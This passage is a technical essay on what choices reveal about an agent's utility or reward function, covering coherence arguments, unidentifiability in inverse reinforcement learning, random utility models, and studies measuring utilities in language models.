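R(s) + γ · (average of V over the next states that a leads to).

All actions available in s share the term R(s), so only the next states can make one action better than another. Two buttons with identical consequences must therefore be equally good. The gates in the table are different states, but if the robot can go directly to the depot or to the customer from either gate, it compares V(depot) with V(customer) at both and must rank them the same way.

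With restrictions of this kind, choices between lotteries again provide information about utility. Suppose a robot can choose between three roads with delivery chances of 25%, 50% and 85%, and the final state shows only whether the parcel arrived. If utility depends only on the final state, expected utility rises or falls steadily with the chance of delivery, so the 50% road can't be the robot's strict favourite. If utility could also depend on actions, a reward for choosing the 50% road could make it the favourite.

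The exclusions concern strict preferences because a constant function belongs to every class and fits any choice by making all options equally good. To use the exclusions, an observer has to assume something about the agent. Suppose the robot strictly prefers a delivery to a loss. If it presses the left button although the right one gives a slightly higher chance of delivery, no function of final outcomes fits its behaviour.

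When rewards are assigned to states, some behaviour can also reveal more about the reward function than other behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) treats the reward function as unknown and studies how likely each action is to be optimal. Suppose one door leads to a room that the agent can never leave, and another leads to a hallway with two such rooms. If the rewards of the three rooms are independent draws from the same continuous distribution and the agent is very patient, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the hallway door is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Taking the other door reveals more about the agent's reward function, because only a third of the functions fit that choice.

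### How much goes into a state

These restrictions work only if states are fairly coarse. If the state includes a log of every button the robot presses, two buttons never have identical consequences. If the log lasts until the end of the trip, even a function of final outcomes can reward an exact sequence of actions, so the last class in the table is as permissive as the first.

This was the main issue between Shah and some of his readers, who objected that nobody who uses coherence arguments has whole histories in mind. The agent that pays to swap fruit in a circle wastes its money only if it cares about fruit and money. If it can care about histories, perhaps it likes going in circles. Shah agreed that the arguments are more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he thought the snapshots had to be very coarse, showing only the features that people care about. The theorem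 applies equally well to snapshots and histories, so a reason to expect one or the other must come from elsewhere. One proposed reason to expect snapshots is that reinforcement learning removes preferences over histories.

AI Impacts offers another reason. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. If pressure towards coherence changes the creature, it will more plausibly come to value a red ball at twelve blue balls than come to want the exact sequence of trades it has already made. That seems right to me if the creature starts out with ordinary preferences about balls, but the argument assumes that it does.

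### Which differences may matter

Broome proposed to restrict outcomes by appealing to rationality. On one version, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If Maurice's fear of looking cowardly is not a good reason for a preference, then staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. On the other version, we may distinguish as many outcomes as we like, but rationality requires indifference between those that don't differ in a way that justifies a preference. Staying at home is then two outcomes, but Maurice must value them equally, so his choices are again irrational.

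Both versions restore the theory's content, but they require a standard for which desires are reasonable. Many decision theorists want to do without such a standard. They follow David Hume in holding that any single preference is acceptable if it is consistent with the others.

Dreier tries a less demanding approach. He suggests asking Maurice whether he would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice that nobody can ever give him. If he would, his extra distinction reflects something he cares about, but if he had simply never noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. Mamou invents Mauricette to show that this test can give the wrong answer. She makes the same three choices, but for her the trip to Rome changes with the alternative, because she gets homesick in Italy when she could have stayed at home. She has no reason to prefer staying at home to mountaineering,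 so she fails the test although her choices make sense.

A more basic problem for an observer of behaviour is that the test concerns a choice that can't occur, so the observer has to rely on what the agent reports. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people could answer the test's questions about the Allais lotteries, where the theorist invented the redescribed outcomes and the agent may not understand them.

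Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues against any limit of this kind. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x anyway and would pay to get it. On Broome's first version, her utility function can't distinguish the two, so she violates expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that her action fits her desire, but the desire is irrational. He sees much of the dispute as verbal. Economists want to predict how people buy goods, so they define utility over goods. Philosophers want a theory of how to pursue goals of any kind, and such a theory should not predict behaviour by itself.

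Schwarz's argument is convincing if the aim is to find out what a trained AI system is pursuing. A rule that forbids unreasonable desires would prevent an observer from attributing a pointless goal to a system that has one. The observer instead needs a hypothesis about what the system cares about, supported by evidence other than the choices the hypothesis is meant to explain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players at a world chess championship. We can safely assume that they want to win and know where the pieces are. Given those assumptions, their moves can easily conflict with expected utility theory.

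### Preferring simple functions

Another way to exclude the copying function is to reject it as too complicated. According to one reply to Shah, every behaviour maximises some utility function, but we should call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts a twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and then selects the twitch is much longer and predicts no better. But most of us would predict a chess program's next move better by looking for a good move than by working through its code.

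Shah objected that people without technical training often predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, even though they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This objection is good if "best" means best for a particular observer, but weaker if it means the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, since the length of that program doesn't depend on the observer, except for a constant set by the choice of programming language. Another reader noted that we usually have to know how a system behaves to find out whether a utility function is the best way to predict it, and by then we may no longer need the prediction.

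Researchers have since made the idea more precise. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a given utility function predicts a policy, allowing for any level of competence. A constant function gets no credit, because it predicts no better than assuming random actions. A policy that minimises a function can score as high as one that maximises it, since neither is likely to happen by accident. But the copying function predicts its policy perfectly, so the score is useful only for a limited set of candidate functions. Vanessa Kosoy's definition, discussed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), instead gives less weight to functions that take a longer program to describe. Computing it would require searching all utility functions and all universal Turing machines.

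Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that favouring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

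If nothing restricts the planner, every reward function fits, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. It is therefore natural to look for the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann point to three pairs that fit any policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces π
- a reward of 1 for the action π takes and 0 for all others, with a greedy planner that maximises the immediate reward
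- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises it

All three pairs are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any such pair gives π, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each of these three takes only a few extra instructions to build from π. So the constant function and the copying function, though they looked absurd, are among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description people would find reasonable, with real desires and specific biases, is longer.

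Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the negative reward with a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The delivery robot could be described as wanting parcels to arrive and planning well, or as wanting to lose them and consistently failing. The two programs are about equally simple because they differ by only a couple of minus signs, but an assistant that believed the second would help the robot lose parcels. More generally, if the assistant knows only the robot's policy, then whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the policy could leave it with at least half of the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return.

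The argument depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the true pair could have the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and state their results for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

Their result explains when the reply to Shah works. Suppose we assume that a chess program plans competently and compare only reward functions. A reward of 1 for winning has a very short description. The copying function is longer because it has to work out the program's moves, which takes a planner as well as the reward for winning. This advantage disappears if the planner is also unknown, because we can then combine the copying function with a trivially simple greedy planner. The search for good moves shifts from the planner to the reward, and the total length stays about the same. A preference for simple goals can therefore exclude the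 copying function only after we have assumed something about how the agent plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. For example, we would call a delivery robot that loses most of its parcels incompetent, and hardly anyone would conclude that its goal was to lose them.

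## What optimal behaviour in a random environment reveals

Suppose an observer knows that the delivery robot's utility depends only on how a trip ends, and that the robot plans perfectly. For a year the robot meets the same road, where crossing gives a 60% chance of delivery, and it always crosses. These trips show only that u(B) is at most 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes far more about utility, but it starts from the agent's preferences between all lotteries. An optimal policy gives only one best choice among the lotteries the environment offers.

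### The best lottery and the full ranking

Skalse and colleagues consider an observer who knows how an agent ranks all probability distributions over the possible paths through an environment, including distributions that no policy could produce. If the agent ranks them by expected return, the ranking determines the return of every path up to a positive affine transformation (Theorem 3.12).

The rewards of single steps are less certain, because reward can be moved between steps without changing the order of the totals. To do this, we attach a number Φ(s) to each state s and add γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, without discounting, the robot could gain an extra 0.2 for reaching the kerb and lose 0.2 for leaving it. Along a path, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the total change is −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the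 same at all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount. The full ranking determines the rewards except for this "potential shaping", the choice of unit and the rewards of steps that can never occur.

Theorem 3.2 covers an observer who knows only which actions are optimal in each state. Every reward function with those optimal actions is consistent with what the observer knows. We can construct all of these functions by choosing any value for each state, then setting the average rewards so that the optimal actions are worth exactly that value and all other actions are worth less. If we give the kerb of the 60% road a value of 5, crossing must be worth 5, but going to the depot could be worth 4.99 or −1,000.

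These constraints are weak. With S states and A actions, there are S·A unknown average rewards. If each state has a single best action, the construction leaves S values and S·(A − 1) shortfalls free, which is also S·A numbers, so the policy bounds the rewards without reducing the number of unknowns. A tie does reduce it, because a second optimal action must have a shortfall of exactly zero.

Ties are rare, though, because a single action is generically best in each state, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. Agents that choose noisily can reveal more. For one standard model of noise, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula with only one free number per state and time step.

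Theorem 3.2 also assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. Otherwise, an action it never takes might be just as good as the one it takes, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit the agent's behaviour. The theorem further assumes that the agent's way of choosing between tied actions contains no hidden information, since an agent could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimals of the probability of picking one of them.

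An observer who sees only the robot's trips, and not its whole policy, learns even less. For places the robot never visits, the trips show only that going there isn't worthwhile, not what the robot would do there.

How much a policy reveals therefore depends on which lotteries the environment contains. Suppose the robot meets 99 roads, one for each whole-percentage chance of delivery from 1% to 99%. If it crosses every road from 60% upwards and uses the depot otherwise, this single policy shows that u(B) is between 0.59 and 0.6. As with the seven calibration questions, this works only if the robot's utility depends on how the trip ends and not on which road it meets.

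### What averages hide

Randomness creates lotteries, but it can also make rewards harder to infer, because only an action's average reward affects whether an agent that maximises expected return should take it. Suppose crossing brings the robot to the customer's front door or back door with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for arriving at either door, and another gives 0 for the front door and 2 for the back door. Crossing has an average reward of 1 under both, so whether the robot should cross does not reveal which of the two it has.

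As long as the odds stay even, the two functions give every action in every state the same expected return, so an observer who knew all these returns still could not tell the functions apart. A deterministic environment doesn't have this problem, because each action has only one result and its reward isn't averaged with another. The full ranking of lotteries would also distinguish the functions, since it includes the comparison between the front door for certain and the back door for certain.

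Now suppose that building works send the robot to the front door 90% of the time. Crossing is still worth 1 under the first function, but under the second it is worth only

0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.2.

If going to the depot is worth 0.5, the robot should cross under one function and use the depot under the other.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. Take any two environments with the same states and actions, and consider the actions whose transition probabilities differ between them. For any list of numbers, one for each of these actions, some reward function keeps all the average rewards of the old environment and produces exactly the listed numbers in the new one. The proof solves two equations for each action. With a reward of x at the front door and y at the back door, they are

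0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

A solution exists for every L, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. For L = −7, the solution is x = −9 and y = 11. An observer who knows exactly what crossing is worth at even odds therefore cannot infer anything about what it is worth at 90 to 10.

The theorem holds for arbitrarily small changes in the odds, but only because rewards may be arbitrarily large. A change to odds of 51 to 49 reduces the value of crossing from 1 to 0 only if the rewards are −49 and 51. If the observer knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, crossing must be worth between 0.98 and 1.02 at the new odds. A learned reward function can therefore still be useful after a small change in the environment if the observer has reason to rule out extreme rewards.

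The theorem also holds only if the reward for a step depends on the successor state (the state where the step ends). If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, each action has a single reward in that state, so there is nothing to average and expected returns determine the reward function uniquely.

This restriction doesn't solve the problem for an observer who sees only choices. Suppose we attach the rewards to the two doors, so that the rewards depend only on the robot's state. A robot that can't choose its door still makes the same choices under both functions at even odds, but different ones at 90 to 10.

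*Human irrationality* (2021) proves that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour can carry no information about an unknown reward parameter. It constructs an environment in which the same action is optimal for every possible value of the parameter. The paper then constructs altered versions of this environment. In each, the best action depends on whether the parameter lies above a threshold specific to that version, so acting optimally in all of them requires knowing the parameter exactly.

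Economists face the same difficulty when they predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could not predict the effect of a large cut from past behaviour alone. Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used them to simulate the car market under other tax rates. Such predictions depend on the assumptions that select one set of preferences from all those that fit the observed behaviour.

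### Inferring an attitude to risk

An agent in a random environment may not maximise its average return, so knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict its behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study an observer who knows the reward and wants to learn the agent's utility function U over total returns. The agent maximises the expected value of U(return), where U is continuous and strictly increasing. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the return over H steps is between 0 and H. Setting U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H fixes the scale.

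As the square-root agent showed, U makes no difference to which policies are optimal when transitions are deterministic, which is Proposition 3.2 of the paper. In a random environment, U matters, but one policy still leaves many candidates. In the paper's Example 4.1, an agent with two steps chooses between these lotteries:

| Return | Chosen action | Rejected action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | – |
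| 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |

The choice implies that

0.1·U(2) + 0.5·U(1.5) + 0.4·U(1) ≥ 0.8·U(1.5) + 0.2·U(1).

Removing what the two sides share and dividing by 0.3 gives

(1/3)·U(2) + (2/3)·U(1) ≥ U(1.5).

On the agent's utility scale, then, a return of 1.5 is at most a third of the way from 1 to 2. A risk-neutral agent would place it halfway, so the observer learns that this agent is not risk-neutral. But U(1) could still be anything between 0 and 2, and each value of U(1) allows a range of values for U(1.5).

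Utility functions that fit the same observed behaviour can have entirely different optimal policies in another environment. In the proof of Proposition 4.1, an agent prefers a lottery with equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. This shows only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Two functions with U(0.25) = 0.01 and U(1) = 1.99 fit this choice, although U(0.75) is 0.02 under the first and 0.99 under the second. If the alternative is instead a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise 0, it is worth 0.597 under both functions. The four-way lottery is worth 0.505 under the first and 0.7475 under the second, so the two functions have no optimal policy in common.

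Proposition 4.2 gives a similar reversal in which the transition probabilities stay the same and the rewards change. The two utility functions in its proof differ at a single return, by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The ambiguity can mislead an imitator even in the original environment. In the proof of Proposition 4.3, the agent takes a sure return of 0.5 over a gamble with a 9% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. One utility function that fits has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) of about 1.11, which makes the two options equally good. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, which makes the gamble worse by a full unit. An imitator that learned the first function might choose the gamble, which would be a serious mistake if the second function were the true one. Assuming that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions would exclude the exact tie but not a near tie, which is just as dangerous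 for an imitator that optimises slightly imperfectly.

Utility over total returns also allows behaviour that a sum of rewards on states and actions rules out. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. An agent that maximises expected return would make the same choice in both cases.

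To see whether people behave this way, the researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards. The participants chose an action for different combinations of state, step and earnings so far. Ten of the 15 let past earnings affect their choices.

This is evidence that the standard model fails for most of the group, although the group was small and answered hypothetical questions. It is weaker evidence for utility over returns, since someone who is trying to reach a target sum, or who weights probabilities, may also take past earnings into account. The other five need not be risk-neutral, because if their utility is exponential, past earnings multiply the differences between all the options by the same factor and so don't affect the choice.

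### Observing several environments

Behaviour in enough different environments does identify U. Proposition 4.5 assumes that the observer sees all the optimal deterministic policies in every environment with a given number of states (at least three), actions (at least two) and steps (at least two). The proof uses the same method as the depot calibration, with a safe action in place of the depot and a risky one in place of the road. Each tie between the two actions gives an equation, in which q is the probability of the risky action's better result.

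One complication is that the two results of the risky action share its first step and therefore that step's reward. The gamble can't have returns of both 0 and H, so the observer can't calibrate everything against the worst and best returns. Lazzati and Metelli get around this with three overlapping gambles:

- U(1.5) = q₁·H + (1 − q₁)·U(1)
- U(1) = q₂·U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)·U(0.5)
- U(0.5) = q₃·U(1)

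The three ties give q₁, q₂ and q₃, leaving three equations in three unknowns. For example, if H = 2 and all three probabilities are one half, the solution is U(0.5) = 0.5, U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, as for a risk-neutral agent. Once the observer knows U(1), they can calibrate returns above 1 against 1 and H, and returns below 1 against 0 and 1.

As with the depot, a finite number of environments generally leaves a range of possible utilities. Lazzati and Metelli ran an algorithm that searches for a utility function that fits the observed behaviour. On the lab members' answers, which came from a single environment, it converged fastest with very large steps. They attribute this partly to the large number of functions that fit. In simulations with several environments, much smaller steps sometimes worked best.

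A similar result holds for an observer who doesn't know the reward function, if the agent maximises expected return. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes representational from experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability is unavoidable, because some reward functions, such as a function and twice that function, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour only in the environments tried so far, and choosing the right environments eliminates it.

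An observer who can choose the environments needs only a few, because one policy can reveal the robot's answers to many questions. Calibrating ten outcomes to within 1/128 took 56 questions when the robot answered them one at a time. The observer can instead ask eight questions at once by using an environment with eight junctions, each offering a choice between a different intermediate outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Seven such environments are enough, provided the observer adjusts the odds of the gambles after each one.

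In practice, observers usually can't set the transition probabilities at will. A researcher might instead ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain, or watch a mouse in several enclosures. For this case, the 2016 paper shows that a simple greedy procedure extracts nearly as much information as possible from a limited number of environments.

According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier researchers had not tried to predict behaviour in new tasks. They mainly used data from one fixed environment, and even those who used several wanted to mimic optimal behaviour in those same environments. Predicting behaviour in new environments does not always require full identification of the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which relies on noisy choices, gives a condition for such prediction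 that is milder than the condition for identifying the reward up to a constant.

These methods assume that the agent has the same goal in every environment and that the observer knows the transition probabilities the agent acts on. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that the observer can't uniquely determine those probabilities from optimal actions, even given the optimal actions for every possible reward function on states and actions. In an environment with n states where every transition is possible, the sets of transition probabilities that fit form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions. With three states, for example, six numbers remain free. If the rewards depend only on states, optimal actions reveal even less.

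### How much harm the ambiguity does

Skalse and colleagues ask whether an ambiguity could change the result of a given application. The size of the possible error also matters, since an observer may be able to tolerate a small one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to calculate that size.

One illustration involves a simulated person, Alice, and a three-lane road with objects on it. Alice values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer doesn't know these values and wants to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in expected return between the two policies is 0.39.

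The observer receives six pieces of information consistent with Alice's values: one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between paths. Among the reward functions that fit all six, the difference in expected return between the two policies ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't even tell which policy Alice prefers.

The usual approach is to pick any reward function that fits and treat it as the true one. The error can be as large as 1.64, when the chosen function lies at one end of the range and the true one at the other. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. This halves the worst possible error without any new information, and the observer also knows how large the error could be. But an error of 0.82 is still more than twice the quantity being estimated, and only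 more informative feedback would reduce it.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies an observer who wants to recover a player's reward well enough to reproduce, at least approximately, its best responses to another player. It finds that behaviour from a single fixed pair of policies can be too uninformative to make the resulting loss arbitrarily small. The other player's policy is part of the player's environment, so watching the same pair for longer only shows the player in the same environment, like watching the delivery robot cross the same 60% road for another year.

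## Choice frequencies and the utilities measured in language models

So far the delivery robot has always picked the option it ranks highest, so watching it choose repeatedly between a guaranteed delivery and the depot would show no more than watching it once. If the robot instead makes mistakes, and makes them more often when two options are close in utility, its error rates measure the distance between the options' utilities, even when neither involves risk. Most measurements of utility in language models rely on this idea.

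### From frequencies to utility differences

In a random utility model, the agent adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The logit model assumes a particular shape for the disturbances, which leads to the formula

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))/τ)).

The temperature τ sets the size of the disturbances. Rearranging gives

ln(P(x over y) / P(y over x)) = (u(x) − u(y))/τ,

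so the logarithm of the odds is proportional to the difference in utility.

Suppose the robot picks a delivery (A) over the depot (B) 73.1% of the time and the depot over a loss (C) 88.1% of the time. The log odds are 1 and 2, so the utility gap between a loss and the depot is twice the gap between the depot and a delivery. If a loss has utility 0 and a delivery has utility 1, u(B) is 2/3. The model also predicts that the robot will pick a delivery over a loss with log odds of 3, or 95.3% of the time, which the observer can check.

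Thurstone's model, from 1927, draws each utility from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If all the variances are equal, the robot's two frequencies imply that u(B) is about 0.66, and that it picks a delivery over a loss 96.4% of the time. This is close to the logit answer.

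Unequal variances make more difference. Suppose the utility of a loss never fluctuates, and the standard deviation of the depot's utility is 0.84 times that of a delivery's. The frequencies of 73.1%, 88.1% and 96.4% then imply that u(B) is about 0.55. With three outcomes, the observer has only three frequencies for four unknowns, but with five or more outcomes there are more frequencies than unknowns.

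### What the observer has to assume about the noise

Debreu counted random choice, along with lotteries and independent factors, among the settings that can make utility cardinal. But the utilities inferred from choice frequencies depend on how errors relate to utility. Suppose the observer knows only that errors become rarer as the utility gap between two options widens, by the same rule for every pair. Then the robot's frequencies show only that u(B) is above one half. If the rule can differ between pairs, they show only the ranking.

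For example, a robot might press the wrong button on 10% of trips, whatever the options, so it picks the better option 90% of the time in every pair. An observer who fitted the logit model to the choices between A and B and between B and C would conclude that u(B) is 0.5. The model would also predict that the robot picks a delivery over a loss 98.8% of the time. The true rate is 90%, so the observer could detect the mistake by checking that pair.

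Someone can also be sure that one option is better without finding it much better. Almost anyone would pick $101 over $100 every time, although the extra dollar matters little to them. A logit model fitted to these choices would give a large difference in utility.

The temperature affects how much an observer can learn in practice. At τ = 0.1, the robot's log odds rise from 1 and 2 to 10 and 20. It then picks the depot over a delivery about once in 22,000 choices, and a loss over the depot about once in 485 million. The log odds still have a ratio of 1 to 2, so an observer with unlimited data could recover u(B) = 2/3. At zero temperature the robot makes no errors, so the observer can learn only its ranking of the outcomes.

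Even at τ = 1, estimating utilities from choice frequencies takes many choices. A thousand choices from each of the two pairs would give a 95% confidence interval for u(B) of about ±0.04. Seven questions about roads gave an interval 0.008 wide, but the robot answering them made no mistakes.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward function than perfect ones. Their Theorem 3.8 assumes that an observer knows how often an agent prefers each trajectory fragment to every other, and that the agent follows the logit rule, which they call Boltzmann noise, at a known temperature. These frequencies determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including the zero point and the unit. This is because, when the agent compares a single step with the empty fragment, whose return is zero, the log odds of preferring the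 step equal its reward divided by the temperature.

Noiseless comparisons could not distinguish rewards of 3, 2 and 1 from rewards of 100, 2 and 1 when no fragment contained more than one of them. With Boltzmann noise at τ = 1, the agent chooses a reward of 3 over a reward of 2 in 73.1% of comparisons, but chooses 100 over 2 practically always.

Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons of complete paths from a starting state. The choice frequencies determine the rewards of all steps the agent can reach, up to potential shaping whose potential has the same value at every starting state. The known temperature also fixes the unit of reward. A full ranking of lotteries over paths determines the same information except for the unit. Noisy choices between paths offered with certainty can therefore replace choices between lotteries.

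Frequencies also make policies more informative. If crossing the road is worth 5 to an optimal robot, its choice to cross shows only that the depot is worth less than 5. If the robot instead follows the logit rule at τ = 1 and crosses 73.1% of the time, the depot must be worth exactly 4. By Theorem 3.3, such a policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that preserve each action's average reward. For example, if the robot is equally likely to arrive at either of the customer's doors, the frequencies are the same whether the rewards there are 1 and 1 or 0 and 2.

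Noisy choice frequencies contain more information than perfect comparisons because they show the margin as well as the winner. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information.

### Two environments

An optimal robot that avoids a road with a 25% chance of delivery and crosses one with an 85% chance shows only that u(B) lies between 0.25 and 0.85. Now suppose the robot follows the logit rule, and crosses the first road on 2.9% of trips and the second on 92.4%. The log odds are −3.5 and 2.5. Under expected utility, they rise in a straight line with the chance of delivery and pass through zero at u(B), so

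u(B) = 0.25 + 0.6 · 3.5/(3.5 + 2.5) = 0.6.

Two roads are enough to determine u(B) exactly, and the slope of the line gives the temperature.

A similar result holds for Markov decision processes in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Researchers call such agents entropy-regularised. In one environment, the frequencies determine how much better one action is than another in the same state. But they don't show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the reward is

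R(s, a) = τ · ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · (average V of the next state),

and every choice of the state values V fits the behaviour.

A second environment with different transition probabilities gives another equation for the same reward. With S states and A actions, there are 2·S·A equations in S·A unknown rewards and 2·S unknown state values. If the agent has at least two actions and the transitions differ enough, these equations determine every reward up to a constant added to all of them. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues credit earlier papers with showing that as few as two sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

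Their own question is which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

The main analysis assumes that the observer knows the temperature. If the observer's estimate is off by the same factor in every environment, only the unit of reward changes, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the policy the same. The problem is more serious if the agent is noisier in one environment than in another, because an observer who assumes a constant temperature would mistake the difference in noise for information about the rewards.

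### The noise in a language model

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program then picks token i with probability

exp(uᵢ/τ) / (exp(u₁/τ) + exp(u₂/τ) + …),

where uᵢ is the token's logit. For two tokens, this is the logit formula above.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling tokens at temperature τ is exactly a random utility model. It is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel-distributed disturbance, scaled by τ, to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. In the limit as τ falls to zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so its choices show only the ranking of the tokens.

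If a model answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B", observers know the form of the noise, which they don't know for people and animals. But it doesn't follow that the logits are utilities. Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit is a utility multiplied by a constant, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The multiplier has to be the same for every prompt, or a gap of one logit would represent different utility differences in different questions. The sampling rule doesn't guarantee this, so it needs testing.

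### Preferences over 500 outcomes

The best-known measurement of utilities in language models uses sampled answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They generally asked each model each question ten times at a temperature of 1, with the two outcomes in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

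The evidence for a ranking is good, at least in large models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' preferences more accurately. This accuracy was calculated from which outcome the model preferred in each pair, ignoring how often the model chose it, so it tests the ranking but not the distances between utilities.

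The study's exchange rates between lives also require only ordinal information. GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country, then finding the numbers of people at which the utilities were equal. Any increasing transformation of the utilities would leave these rates unchanged, as with Hicks and Allen's rates of exchange between goods. The utility scale matters only because the researchers used a logarithmic curve to estimate utilities for numbers of people they hadn't asked about.

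Another experiment tested cardinal structure. The researchers added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from choice frequencies in the same way. They compared this estimate with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The mean absolute difference was smaller for larger models.

This test compares a scale derived from noise with one derived from risk, and these can differ even for an agent that satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose the robot ranks lotteries by expected utility with u(B) = 0.6, but its error rates depend on differences in the square of expected utility. The noise scale then assigns 0.36 to both the depot and a road with a 60% chance of delivery. But it assigns 1 to a delivery and 0 to a loss, so the average for that road is 0.6. The robot therefore fails the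 test, even though in any pair it more often chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

Passing the test is therefore more informative than failing it. If every lottery's utility on the noise scale equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the model's usual choices rank lotteries by expected utility, and the two scales agree. The difference shrinks in larger models, which suggests that they come closer to this equality, but a small average difference doesn't establish exact agreement.

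The researchers found a similar trend for events whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of wins by individual candidates. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have smaller mismatches (the correlation was −67.6%). Here the model's beliefs about who would win could also cause a mismatch.

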